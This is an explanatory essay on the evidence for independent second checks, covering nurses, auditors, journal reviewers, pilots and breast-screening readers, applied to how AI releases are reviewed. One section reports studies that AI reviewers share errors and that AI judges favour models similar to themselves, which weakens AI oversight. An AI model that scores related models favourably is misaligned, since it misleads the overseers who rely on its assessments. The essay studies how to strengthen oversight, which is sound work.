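The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient-safety organisation, recommends double checks for a few high-risk tasks. According to ISMP's *Independent Double Checks*, a nurse who holds up a syringe and announces the dose has already influenced the colleague who is supposed to check it. The two should work out the answer separately and then compare results. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners regarded independence as essential, and three quarters preferred to do the check together.

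Experiments with radiologists suggest that the first answer can strongly influence even experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46% of the time when it was wrong. Less experienced radiologists did far worse than the very experienced ones when the suggestion was wrong.

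Reviewers of an AI release who start from the company's draft risk assessment are in a similar position to these radiologists. They could instead judge from the raw test results whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, and write down their answer before seeing the company's. This would take some extra time.

A checker can be told what to check without being told the answer. In *Checking it twice*, White, Trbovich and colleagues (2010) had chemotherapy nurses look for planted errors with two different checklists. ISMP reports that nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with a checklist that didn't remind them to verify the patient's identity, and 80% with one that did. For AI releases, a specific checklist should help checkers catch known failures, such as a filter that someone switched off during testing, but it can't include a danger that nobody has thought of.

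### What made pollution auditors more truthful

The nurses in these trials had little to gain from hiding an error, but an outside reviewer can lose a client by reporting one. The best experiment on this problem involved factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year to measure emissions and sends a report to the state regulator.

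*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system was largely corrupt. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below what it cost to take and analyse the samples, which suggests that auditors often didn't take them all. The rules already contained sensible safeguards, but they didn't prevent the corruption. Auditors needed new certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

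The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
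- In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on how closely the readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Such false reports were 23 percentage points (about 80%) less common under the new system. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

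The same audit firms reported more truthfully at plants that couldn't dismiss them, so the improvement wasn't simply a result of honest auditors replacing dishonest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems.

The experiment shows that the four changes worked as a group, but it can't show how much each contributed, because every plant under the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A higher fee alone wouldn't stop an auditor from taking a bribe. Repeat measurements do little if the auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to get hired next year, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the work. The economic reasoning is convincing, but the experiment didn't test it. Accuracy pay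 started a year after the other changes, so there is slightly more evidence about its separate effect. Duflo and colleagues found signs that it improved reporting further, but they had no randomised comparison for it, so something else that changed between the two years could be responsible.

Evaluators chosen by an AI developer have some of the same incentives as auditors under the old system in Gujarat, even if the developer doesn't pay them, because they may need its goodwill to get access to the next model. Someone other than the developer could assign the evaluators and fix their fees without much technical difficulty. Repeat measurement is harder to copy. A second laboratory could rerun a sample of an evaluator's tests, much as an engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and take another reading, but nobody can check a forecast that a model will cause no serious harm by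 measuring again. Plant operators in Gujarat also had reason to fear an accurate report, since the regulator often penalised violations and could have a plant's electricity cut off. An accurate report on an AI model may change much less if the developer is free to ignore it.

### AI models as second checkers

AI reviewers are cheap enough that a company could have ten models examine every change to a safeguard. Whether ten are much better than one depends on how often they make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time.

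When both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This matters most to a company that runs two models and investigates whenever they disagree, because it would see no disagreement in those cases. The dependence in the nuclear formula is different, since it concerns how often the second checker fails at all. Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, tended to share more errors. More worryingly, larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. A second opinion from a competitor's model may therefore help less than it seems to, and its value could shrink as models improve.

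*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models acting as judges were biased towards models similar to themselves, giving them higher scores. If a developer uses one of its models to assess a closely related one, the assessment is likely to be too favourable.

Shared errors would matter less if each reviewer caught nearly everything, but models from early 2025 missed most of the known errors in a test on published research. Son and colleagues built the test, called SPOT, from 83 scientific papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or a retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of these errors, and only about 6% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Some of the other 94% may have been real errors that nobody had noticed, so the false-alarm rate is uncertain. Models have improved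 so much since then that these figures are a poor guide to what a current model would catch. But the test resembles a release review more closely than most tests do, because the reviewer has to find a flaw in a long technical argument without knowing whether there is one.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code that another model had written. It caught more bugs than people paid to review the same kind of code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, which is a good reason to keep a person in the review. Code is a favourable case, though, because a reviewer can often run the program to check whether a bug is real.

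A developer could measure dependence between AI reviewers by planting defects in thousands of copies of the file for a past release, far more than executives could review. The results would cover only the kinds of defect that the developer's staff had thought to plant.

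## Experiments on seniority and the finding of errors

The nurses and physicians in these trials mostly checked colleagues of similar rank, but an AI release usually moves up a hierarchy, with engineers running the tests, specialists writing the report and an executive signing it. Whether the executive's seniority improves the check depends on how many errors senior people find, whether they accept correction, and whether their juniors tell them when they are wrong. Researchers have mostly studied these factors separately, and a company can do well on one and badly on another.

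### What auditors of different ranks find

Accounting firms are a good place to study rank because superiors there routinely review their subordinates' work. An audit team records its tests of a client's accounts in working papers, which higher-ranking auditors review before the firm issues its opinion. Staff auditors are the most junior, and auditors with the title "senior" rank between them and managers.

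*The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) describes two kinds of audit error. A mechanical error is a miscalculated or miscopied number, which a reviewer can find with little judgement. A conceptual error is a misuse of an audit procedure or a misreading of its result, so that nobody does the further work the result requires. In an AI release file, copying a test score wrongly from a log would be a mechanical error, and being reassured by a low score when the testers hadn't tried hard enough would be a conceptual one.

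In an experiment that Robert Ramsay published in 1994, audit managers were better than seniors at finding conceptual errors, while seniors were better at finding mechanical ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, compared seniors with staff auditors, the rank below, on a hypothetical set of working papers. The seniors did better on conceptual errors and the staff auditors on mechanical ones. Together, the results suggest that what auditors notice shifts gradually from mechanical to conceptual errors as they rise in rank.

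The usual explanation is that auditors of different ranks organise their knowledge of errors differently. In 2010, Harding still called this premise "untested" in *Understanding the structure of audit workpaper error knowledge*. Managers may also skip the arithmetic because they expect someone below them to have checked it. Recent practice probably matters too. In Carrasco (2016), staff auditors who had prepared basic audit tasks before reviewing working papers found more of the planted mechanical errors than staff who had only reviewed. An executive who last ran a safety test several years ago no longer has that advantage.

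Harding and Trotman also pooled the errors found by two reviewers. Pairs made up of a senior and a staff auditor did better than pairs of two seniors or two staff auditors. An invented example shows why. Suppose a senior finds 60% of conceptual errors and 30% of mechanical ones, a staff auditor finds the reverse, and the two kinds are equally common. Each auditor working alone then finds 45% of all errors, whether senior or staff. If misses are independent, two seniors find 1 − 0.4² = 84% of conceptual errors but only 1 − 0.7² = 51% of mechanical ones, or about 68% overall. A senior and a staff auditor find 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72% of each kind, and so 72% overall.

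Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error Detection by Industry‐Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, found the same division of strengths between seniors and managers. They too pooled the results of people who had worked alone. Pooling probably overstates how well real teams do, because people who work alone can't relax the way the less experienced nurses did in the 2026 trial of double checking.

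In *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, Bamber and Ramsay (1997) found that reviewers who concentrated on one kind of error were less accurate than reviewers who looked for everything. They reported in a later article for practitioners that specializing didn't save effort either. The professional literature of the 1990s had recommended using each rank's strength by having managers look only for conceptual errors and seniors only for mechanical ones. These results suggest that a company that wants both strengths should instead ask both people to review the whole file, even if each will do part of it badly.

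Seniority has a modest effect compared with the number of errors that all reviewers miss. Gold and colleagues write that audit reviewers rarely find more than half of the planted errors, even in highly simplified experiments. Knowledge of the client's industry seems to matter a great deal. In Owhoso and colleagues' experiment, specialists found about 75% of the errors that are common in their own industry. Reviewers also overestimate how reliable their judgements about errors are, and *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found no difference in this overconfidence between staff auditors and seniors.

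The people in these experiments were at most a few promotions apart and had all trained in the same work. An audit manager is much more familiar with working papers than the head of an AI company is with a set of biology tests, so the results support using an experienced specialist as the reviewer more than using a chief executive. Real reviews also differ from experiments in that the people who prepare a file know who will read it. According to Gold and colleagues, preparers tailor their papers to the errors a reviewer cares about, and whether the reviewer finds errors depends partly on whether they notice this tailoring. Staff at an AI company who know which graphs the chief executive always asks about will make sure those graphs are right.

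### Journal reviewers and code reviewers

Scientific journals separate rank from control better than accounting firms do, because a professor who reviews a manuscript has no authority over the people who wrote it. Reviewing a manuscript is also much like assessing a safety report, since both require judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

Reviewers usually miss most of the serious flaws in a paper. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors planted in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training, whether face to face or from a self-study package, made little difference.

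The error reviewers reported most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how the supposed trial had assigned its patients. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper reported this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Many reviewers therefore accepted a paper, or asked for revisions, without noticing a flaw that undermines the whole result. A favourable review is weak evidence that the reviewer looked for such a flaw and found none.

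Schroter and colleagues' published summary doesn't compare senior and junior reviewers. The largest study that does, *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007), is observational. It surveyed 306 reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* about their careers. Editors had rated each of their 2,856 reviews on a five-point scale. Academic rank didn't predict the quality of a review, nor did formal training in appraising research or experience of leading a funded project.

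The few characteristics that did predict quality were almost useless for choosing reviewers. Reviewers who worked at a university-run hospital wrote somewhat better reviews. Members of editorial boards and people who had assessed grant applications also did somewhat better, but each group did so on only one of two measures. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review chosen at random, the full statistical model would have picked the acceptable one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

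Callaham and Tercier's abstract lists relative youth as a significant predictor, but in their detailed results it was significant only before they adjusted for the reviewers' other characteristics. Before that adjustment, reviewers with at most ten years' experience after training had about 1.7 times the odds of writing an acceptable review. The study therefore gives little reason to prefer younger reviewers and no reason to prefer professors.

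Two features of the data could hide a real benefit of experience. The journal had already stopped using people who regularly wrote poor reviews, which left only 7% of the reviews in the two unsatisfactory categories. Editors also scored the quality of the whole review rather than counting the errors found, so a professor who identified a fatal flaw in a four-line review might get a low score even though the review was very useful.

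But earlier studies point the same way. Callaham and Tercier summarise four, none of which found that higher academic rank improved reviews. In one, from the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, high-ranking reviewers with a reputation as leaders in their field had the lowest proportion of good reviews and most often declined to review. Another, at the BMJ, found that reviewers under 40 and those trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, though these characteristics explained only 2% of the variation in quality. Callaham and Tercier suggest that younger reviewers may spend more time on reviews and have fewer competing duties. The BMJ study casts some doubt on time spent as an explanation, because the time reviewers reported spending didn't predict quality.

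Choosing someone for relevant specialist knowledge looks more promising than choosing someone for high rank. The journal *Medicina Clínica* sent a random selection of manuscripts to a statistician as well as the usual two clinical reviewers, and *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* found that this improved the articles. The statistical reviewers with degrees in the subject were about 33 years old on average, much younger than those who had come to statistics from medicine and related fields.

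Junior reviewers can also do well on a narrow task with good tools. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, early-career researchers used an online checklist to look for missing information in reports of 120 clinical trials. They detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. The comparison can't separate the effect of career stage from the effects of the checklist and the accompanying training. Checking whether a report states something is also closer to mechanical than conceptual work.

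Edmundson and colleagues found a similar result in a small software study, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013). They hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security weaknesses. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real weaknesses also tended to report more that didn't exist, so some of the apparent difference in skill may have reflected how willing they were to report a suspected weakness.

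### Power and the taking of advice

An executive who misses an error can still make the right decision by listening to someone who found it. Psychologists study this with tasks in which a participant makes an estimate, sees another person's estimate, and then gives a final answer. If she first says 100, sees 140 and settles on 110, she has moved a quarter of the way, so the advice has a weight of 0.25. Most people would do better to move further, because averaging two equally good estimates with independent errors halves the expected squared error.

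See, Morrison and colleagues (2011) reported four studies in *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy*. In the first, professionals who rated themselves as more powerful at work took advice less readily, according to their co-workers. This alone doesn't show that power was the cause, because stubborn people may get promoted more often. But in two of the other studies, the researchers manipulated how powerful participants felt, and those who felt more powerful gave advice less weight. Greater confidence in their own first judgement explained part of the effect. In the last study, the powerful participants' final answers were also less accurate.

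*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) found that participants who felt powerful discounted an expert's advice and a novice's about equally, while those who didn't gave the expert's more weight. This is worrying for release decisions, since it implies that an executive could treat a biosecurity specialist's objection like a casual remark from a colleague in another department. The effect shrank when the researchers led powerful participants to feel that they were cooperating with their advisers.

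The same three researchers studied teams in *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013). Leaders who felt powerful talked more, the other members communicated less openly, and the team did worse at its task. These effects appeared only when the leader held a formal position, presumably because people defer to a title more readily than to a talkative equal. An executive who opens a release meeting by explaining at length why the model is ready may therefore never learn what the others know.

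Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers. She denies committing misconduct. The general finding about power and advice doesn't depend on her work, because See and colleagues are a separate team. The result about teams has less independent support.

In all these experiments, participants in the powerful condition knew no more than anyone else, so they had no good reason to trust themselves more. In a company, a senior executive often does know more than the person objecting, and should then give the objection less weight. But the experiments show that feeling powerful raises confidence even when knowledge is the same, and an executive probably has trouble telling whether their confidence comes from power or knowledge. Running a company for ten years may also have a larger or smaller effect than feeling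 powerful for half an hour in a laboratory.

### When a junior sees a senior's mistake

An executive can consider only the objections that reach her. The authority gradient is the difference in rank between two people as it affects whether the junior person challenges the senior one. Hospitals have studied it most, usually by having an actor or accomplice give a wrong order.

In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), Charles Hofling and colleagues had a man telephone 22 nurses on duty. He gave the name of a doctor they had never met and told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug, twice the maximum daily dose on the label. Twenty-one of the nurses set out to give it before an observer stopped them. The researchers had also asked 12 other nurses and 21 nursing students what they would do in this situation. Ten of the nurses and all the students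 said they wouldn't give the drug.

The gap between these answers and the nurses' behaviour is as useful a finding as the 21 out of 22. An AI company that asks its staff whether they would object to an unsafe release should expect far more of them to say yes than would actually object.

A replication gave almost the opposite result. Rank and Jacobson (1977) had doctors order an excessive dose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and let the nurses talk to their colleagues as usual. Only two of the 18 nurses were ready to give it. Attitudes to doctors had also changed in the intervening decade, so we can't tell which difference mattered. But it makes sense that someone who knows the subject and can consult a colleague is harder to push into a mistake.

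More recent simulations use doctors in training. Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, put anaesthesia trainees in a simulated emergency in which a supervisor ordered a blood transfusion for a patient who had refused transfusions under any circumstances for religious reasons. Most trainees complied. Most didn't question the order at all, even when the researchers had set up the team without a strong hierarchy. Some trainees may have sincerely thought that saving the patient's life came first, so their compliance isn't purely a measure of deference, but their failure to raise the matter is harder to excuse.

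Friedman, Hayter and colleagues (2015), in *Power and conflict*, randomly assigned 34 trainees to work with a consultant who acted either strict or open while making clearly wrong decisions about a patient's airway. Each trainee had four chances to object. The median of their best scores for challenging him was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the open one. If his manner made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just over the usual 5% limit. An experiment with 34 people could easily miss a moderate benefit, so openness may help a little. Friedman and colleagues concluded that trainees in general failed to challenge their seniors effectively.

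Some studies have found contrary results. In *Speak up! Barriers to challenging erroneous decisions of seniors in anaesthesia*, trainees with only one or two years of anaesthesia challenged a scripted error effectively, and those with two years did so faster. In separate focus groups, more senior trainees described barriers to speaking up, including worries about relationships and weighing the risks against the benefits. Carrasco found that staff auditors did some of their work better when a high-ranking auditor was physically present.

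Deference can also start before anyone decides whether to speak. People tend to interpret new evidence as supporting the conclusion they already favour while they are still reading it, which psychologists call predecisional distortion. Kim studied this in auditors whose supervisor had a view of the matter, in *The impact of hierarchical distance on the level of predecisional distortion*. The distortion was greatest when the supervisor was clearly an expert. Kim points out that this may do less harm than people assume and could even make audits more efficient, which is reasonable because an expert is usually right. But when the expert is wrong, a junior reviewer who knows the expert's view is likely to read the evidence the same way and find nothing to object to.

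Someone can also find an error after the official review is over, when reporting it embarrasses the people who approved the file. Gold and colleagues studied this situation in an experiment with more than 190 auditors from six firms in Germany. Each auditor discovered an error that probably affected the client's accounts, which had not yet been issued. The researchers varied whether the office treated mistakes as something to learn from or to punish, whether the auditor or a colleague had made the error, and whether the error was mechanical or conceptual.

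Auditors were more willing to report errors in the tolerant office, mainly because they were more willing to report a colleague's error there. In the punitive office, they were less willing to report a colleague's error than their own. Both effects appeared only for mechanical errors, not conceptual ones. A more forgiving culture may therefore help get wrong numbers reported but do little to get wrong interpretations reported. The paper was preliminary and measured what auditors said they would do. In Hofling's study, what nurses said they would do was a very poor guide to what nurses did.

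### Training in speaking up

Hospitals have tried to solve the problem by teaching junior staff how to object. In one common technique, advocacy-inquiry, the junior says what she has noticed and why it worries her, then asks for the senior's reasoning. For example, she might say, "The patient's blood pressure has dropped since we gave the drug, and I'm worried it's an allergic reaction. How do you see it?" This is easier to say to a consultant than "you're wrong" and harder to ignore than a hint.

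Trials of teaching trainees to speak up have had mixed results. Pian-Smith, Simon and Minehart found that teaching improved how trainees spoke up to other physicians in simulated obstetric cases. Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), in *Challenging authority during an emergency*, taught some anaesthesia trainees specifically how to challenge a supervisor and gave others only general training in teamwork. Those taught to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency. The comparison is demanding because both groups had some training, and the result suggests that a general course on communication isn't enough.

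*Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) describes a randomised trial of a simulation-based workshop for practising anaesthetists, run in Boston between 2008 and 2011. The participants had to raise a problem that came from a surgeon, a nurse or a fellow anaesthetist. Unlike the successful trials with trainees, the workshop did not bring the improvement the researchers wanted. Habits may be harder to change after years of practice, or the workshop may have been too short. The trainees may also have been quicker to work out what the simulation was testing.

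Training journal reviewers, who don't answer to a boss, has had equally modest results. Cochrane, which compiles reviews of medical evidence, concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve the detection of errors. Mentoring by a senior reviewer hasn't clearly helped either. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled a trial of mentoring with trials of workshops and written feedback and found no effect on the quality of reviews, though the estimate was imprecise.

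The staff who would object to an AI release are mostly established professionals, so the Boston trial is probably the better guide to how a workshop would affect them. Training is cheap and some of it works, but a company that relies on it depends on people remembering a technique when it is most awkward to use.

### What a senior approver can catch in a release file

No published experiment appears to have compared senior and junior reviewers on an AI release decision. The evidence below concerns auditors, journal reviewers and hospital staff, so applying it to AI releases is an inference. The table lists some errors that a release file might contain and who would probably be best placed to find them.

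| Possible error | Kind | Who is probably best placed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The report gives a different score from the test log | Mechanical | An engineer who works with the logs |
| The tests used an earlier version of the model than the one due for release | Mechanical | An engineer with access to the deployment system |
| Testers gave the model too few attempts, so the score understates its ability | Conceptual | An experienced evaluation specialist |
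| The report treats success on known attacks as proof that a filter will stop new ones | Conceptual | A specialist, or a senior approver with a technical background |
| The approval assumes vetted customers, but another department plans a wider launch | Conceptual | A senior approver who knows both plans |

The last row is the clearest case for seniority itself. An executive may be the only person who knows what two departments intend, and an engineer could not learn that through skill in testing. For the other conceptual errors, the audit experiments are evidence for using people with long experience of the particular work. Some executives have that experience, probably including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. But he is also the sort of acknowledged expert whose opinion would most influence other people's reading if they learned it first.

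Senior approvers are in a poor position to find mechanical errors, which can be as dangerous as other kinds. An executive can't tell from a summary that an engineer has loaded the wrong version of a safety filter. Someone close to the systems should therefore examine the file and the deployed model, and should have the authority to delay the release over what looks like a detail.

An approver's mistake gets corrected only if a reviewer notices it, speaks up and persuades the approver. Suppose a junior reviewer notices half of the mistakes, speaks up about 40% of those, and persuades the approver half the time. Only 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10% of the mistakes get corrected, even though the reviewer is as good at noticing mistakes as a typical auditor in the experiments. These figures are invented, but they show where a change in procedure would help most. If reviewers have to write down their findings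 before they know the approver's view, they should report most of the mistakes they notice, and the share corrected would rise towards 25%. If the release also can't go ahead until someone other than the approver has resolved the objection, the share could approach 50%, and raising it further would require a reviewer who notices more mistakes.

Some objections will be mistaken, and a company can limit the delay they cause by sending disputed findings to a second specialist who hasn't heard the executive's opinion. Checking a mechanical error may take minutes, since the specialist can compare the report with the log. A conceptual dispute will take longer and may not end in agreement, and the executive's judgement is most likely to be useful in disputes of this kind.

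## Operating records from cockpits, hospitals and software teams

The experiments on rank and double checking lasted minutes or hours, and many participants knew that researchers were watching. Airlines, hospitals and software companies have used second checks in ordinary work for decades, and their records include real crashes and deaths. But most of these checks were not assigned at random. A nurse may ask for a second check because a dose worries her, and a captain may take the controls because the weather is bad. A difference in outcomes can therefore come from the circumstances rather than the check.

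### Captains and first officers

An airliner normally has a captain, who has final authority, and a more junior first officer. One of them flies while the other monitors the flight and is supposed to challenge mistakes. They usually swap roles after each flight, so first officers spend about half their flights checking someone who outranks them.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part (*A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers*, 1994). A crew member failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's error in 31 of the 37 (84%), and the captain was flying in 30 (81%).

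The 84% is weak evidence of how often monitoring fails, because the sample contains only accidents. Suppose first officers catch 970 of every 1,000 dangerous errors by captains, and the other 30 errors end in crashes. Every crash would involve a failure to challenge, even though first officers caught 97% of the errors. The percentage also depends on which accidents investigators count and what they call a failure. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, looked at 169 accidents at major airlines from 1983 to 1995. It attributed about 30% partly to the pilots' performance, and found poor teamwork in at least a third of those.

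The captain was flying in 81% of the accidents, although captains fly about half of all flights. Captains may keep the hardest flights for themselves, which could explain the difference. The NTSB therefore set aside 22 accidents in which the circumstances, such as bad weather or an error while taxiing, might have favoured having the captain at the controls. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If captains and first officers had been equally likely to be flying, a split at least this heavy towards captains would occur by chance about four times in a thousand. Even so, the agency wrote in its *Safety Recommendation* (1994) that it could draw no conclusion from this finding alone.

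In *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents*, Becker and Ayton (2024) identified who was flying in 841 accidents and incidents worldwide between 2000 and 2020. The captain was flying in 71% of them, and in 80% of the accidents that destroyed the aircraft or damaged it beyond repair.

Becker and Ayton also tested the assumption that captains fly half the time, using collisions with birds and other animals, which should happen equally often whoever is flying. The captain was flying in 14 of 30 such collisions. The check is clever, but 30 cases are compatible with captains flying anywhere from about 28% to 66% of the time. It also can't show who flies in difficult conditions, and Becker and Ayton did not exclude bad-weather flights.

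Some captains were flying only because they had taken over from a first officer in trouble, or because both pilots were using the controls at once. If the first officer counts as the pilot in all 107 of these cases, the captain's share falls from 71% to 58%, which is still more than half. Becker and Ayton could identify who was flying in only 37% of the events they selected. A smaller review of 50 US accidents by Boss (2012) found no association.

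The share of accidents that happened with the captain flying rose between 2000 and 2020, although training in teamwork and speaking up had been mandatory for pilots since 1995. The rise is disappointing, but it doesn't show that the training failed, because accidents may have become rarer whoever was flying, but fallen faster with the first officer.

### Rank is only one explanation

First officers' reluctance to challenge captains could produce this pattern, but so could the captain's workload, since a captain who is flying has less attention left for decisions. Jentsch, Barnett and colleagues studied incident reports in *Who is flying this plane anyway?* (1999) and found that captains lost track of the situation more often when they were at the controls. First officers also tend to have less experience, so they may not recognise a captain's error.

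Monitoring pilots sometimes fail to catch an error in time because they are busy with other duties. Dismukes and colleagues found this in 35 of the 107 pilot-reported incidents they studied. In 13 of those 35, the pilot was looking down at another task, most often paperwork or programming the flight computer. A company that gives safety reviewers a full load of other work can expect the same problem, whatever the reviewers' rank.

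If rank were the main cause, poor teamwork should be especially common when the captain is flying. Becker and Ayton found no such association across all the events they could assess, but they did find one among accidents that destroyed the aircraft. The captain was flying in 82% of these accidents with a teamwork problem and 57% of those without. Only 21 of these accidents had no teamwork problem, and one of the researchers, an airline pilot, made most of the judgements about teamwork.

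The NTSB's records better indicate what first officers find hard to challenge. Investigators recorded a failure to challenge for 28 of the 51 poor tactical decisions, but only 11 of the 73 procedural errors, such as skipping a checklist. Most of the unchallenged decisions were failures to act, typically by a captain who continued a badly aligned or overly fast approach when he should have climbed away and tried again.

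The NTSB could not determine whether the monitoring pilots had missed these errors or had noticed them and kept quiet. Its explanation is convincing either way. A first officer can point to a switch in the wrong position, and nobody can reasonably disagree. But questioning a decision to continue means questioning the captain's judgement, and there is no obvious moment to do it. Staff at an AI company face a similar difficulty when a launch date approaches and the evidence for delay builds up gradually. Requiring someone to justify going ahead at a fixed point would at least give staff a moment to object.

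In 7 of the 16 accidents for which data were available, the pilots were on their first flight together. The NTSB estimated that this was true of only 3% to 11% of flights at four airlines. NASA had also found in a simulator experiment that pilots who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors. A stranger may be more independent but may also misunderstand what a colleague is doing, so an outside reviewer of an AI release probably needs time with the developer's systems before the first real decision.

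The aviation data are fairly favourable to one kind of senior approval. Accidents seem less common when the junior pilot flies and the senior one monitors, much as engineers prepare a release file and an executive reviews it. At least one European airline required the first officer to fly part of the descent so that the captain could concentrate on the whole situation. It is more worrying when an executive has pushed for a launch and relies on subordinates to object.

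### Double checks on children's wards

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the medical records to find errors.

Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses. For 93% of these, the second nurse did a "primed" check, meaning the first nurse had shared information that could influence the result. Only 36 doses, or 1%, received an independent check.

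Errors were about as common with these required checks as without them. The estimated odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% lower to 21% higher. The comparison group was also small and unusual, consisting of doses for which nurses had skipped or not completed a required check. Nurses might have skipped checks when the ward was busy and errors were more likely, or when the dose was simple and errors were less likely. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to determine whether independent checking works.

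The results were better when the check was optional. Nurses chose to double-check about a quarter of the doses that didn't require it, and Westbrook and colleagues found that errors were less common and less serious in the doses they checked. People may check more carefully when they have a reason to ask for help, or careful nurses may both ask for more checks and make fewer errors. If the first explanation is right, AI developers should let any employee call for a second review, in addition to requiring reviews at fixed points.

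Double checks also took a lot of time, averaging 6.4 minutes each, which Westbrook and colleagues convert to 107 hours per 1,000 doses. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a later review of why nurses skip checks, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main barriers. These are mostly staffing problems, so telling nurses to be more conscientious is unlikely to solve them.

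Koyama and colleagues' 2020 systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found little good evidence on the question. Ten of its 13 studies were observational, and Koyama and colleagues rated only three as good quality. One of these found fewer errors with double checking, another found no association, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy. Most of the 13 didn't report whether the checks were independent, so a null result could mean either that independent checks don't help or that the checks weren't independent.

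Comparisons between hospitals are even harder to interpret. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units for newborns, found that units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double checks didn't differ significantly from those that checked everything. Checking some drugs is unlikely to be far more dangerous than checking none. Units with many errors may have introduced selective checks in response, or their staff may just report errors more honestly.

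### Two readers for one mammogram

Breast screening provides much better data, because two people judge the same image and later tests show whether a woman they called back had cancer. In England, two readers examine each mammogram. If they disagree about whether the woman needs more tests, a third reader or a group usually decides.

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2018) covers a year of results for 805,206 women. The programme detected 7,055 cancers, including 627 (about 9%) that only the second reader had spotted. The first readers alone would have called back 4.8% of the women. Calling back everyone either reader flagged would have raised this to 6.2%, but resolving the disagreements brought it down to 4.1%. The second reading therefore found more cancers with fewer women called back.

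This is the strongest evidence in this section for a second check. It also shows that a company can avoid many of the extra false alarms by investigating disagreements rather than stopping whenever one reviewer objects. But the 9% figure probably overstates the benefit. The cancers that only the second reader found tended to be smaller and less aggressive, and some might never have harmed the patient. The study also can't count cancers that both readers missed, and first readers might look harder if nobody were reading after them.

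Some English breast screening centres let the second reader see the first reader's decision, and others hide it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper and colleagues, 2022) compared the two practices using data on more than a million women. Second readers were more likely to call a woman back if they could see that the first reader had done so. Hiding the first decision therefore made the second more independent. Centres that hid it called back slightly fewer women, but there was no clear difference in the number of cancers found. The case for hiding the first decision is weaker here than in the laboratory experiment in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions, perhaps because these readers were used to disagreeing with colleagues.

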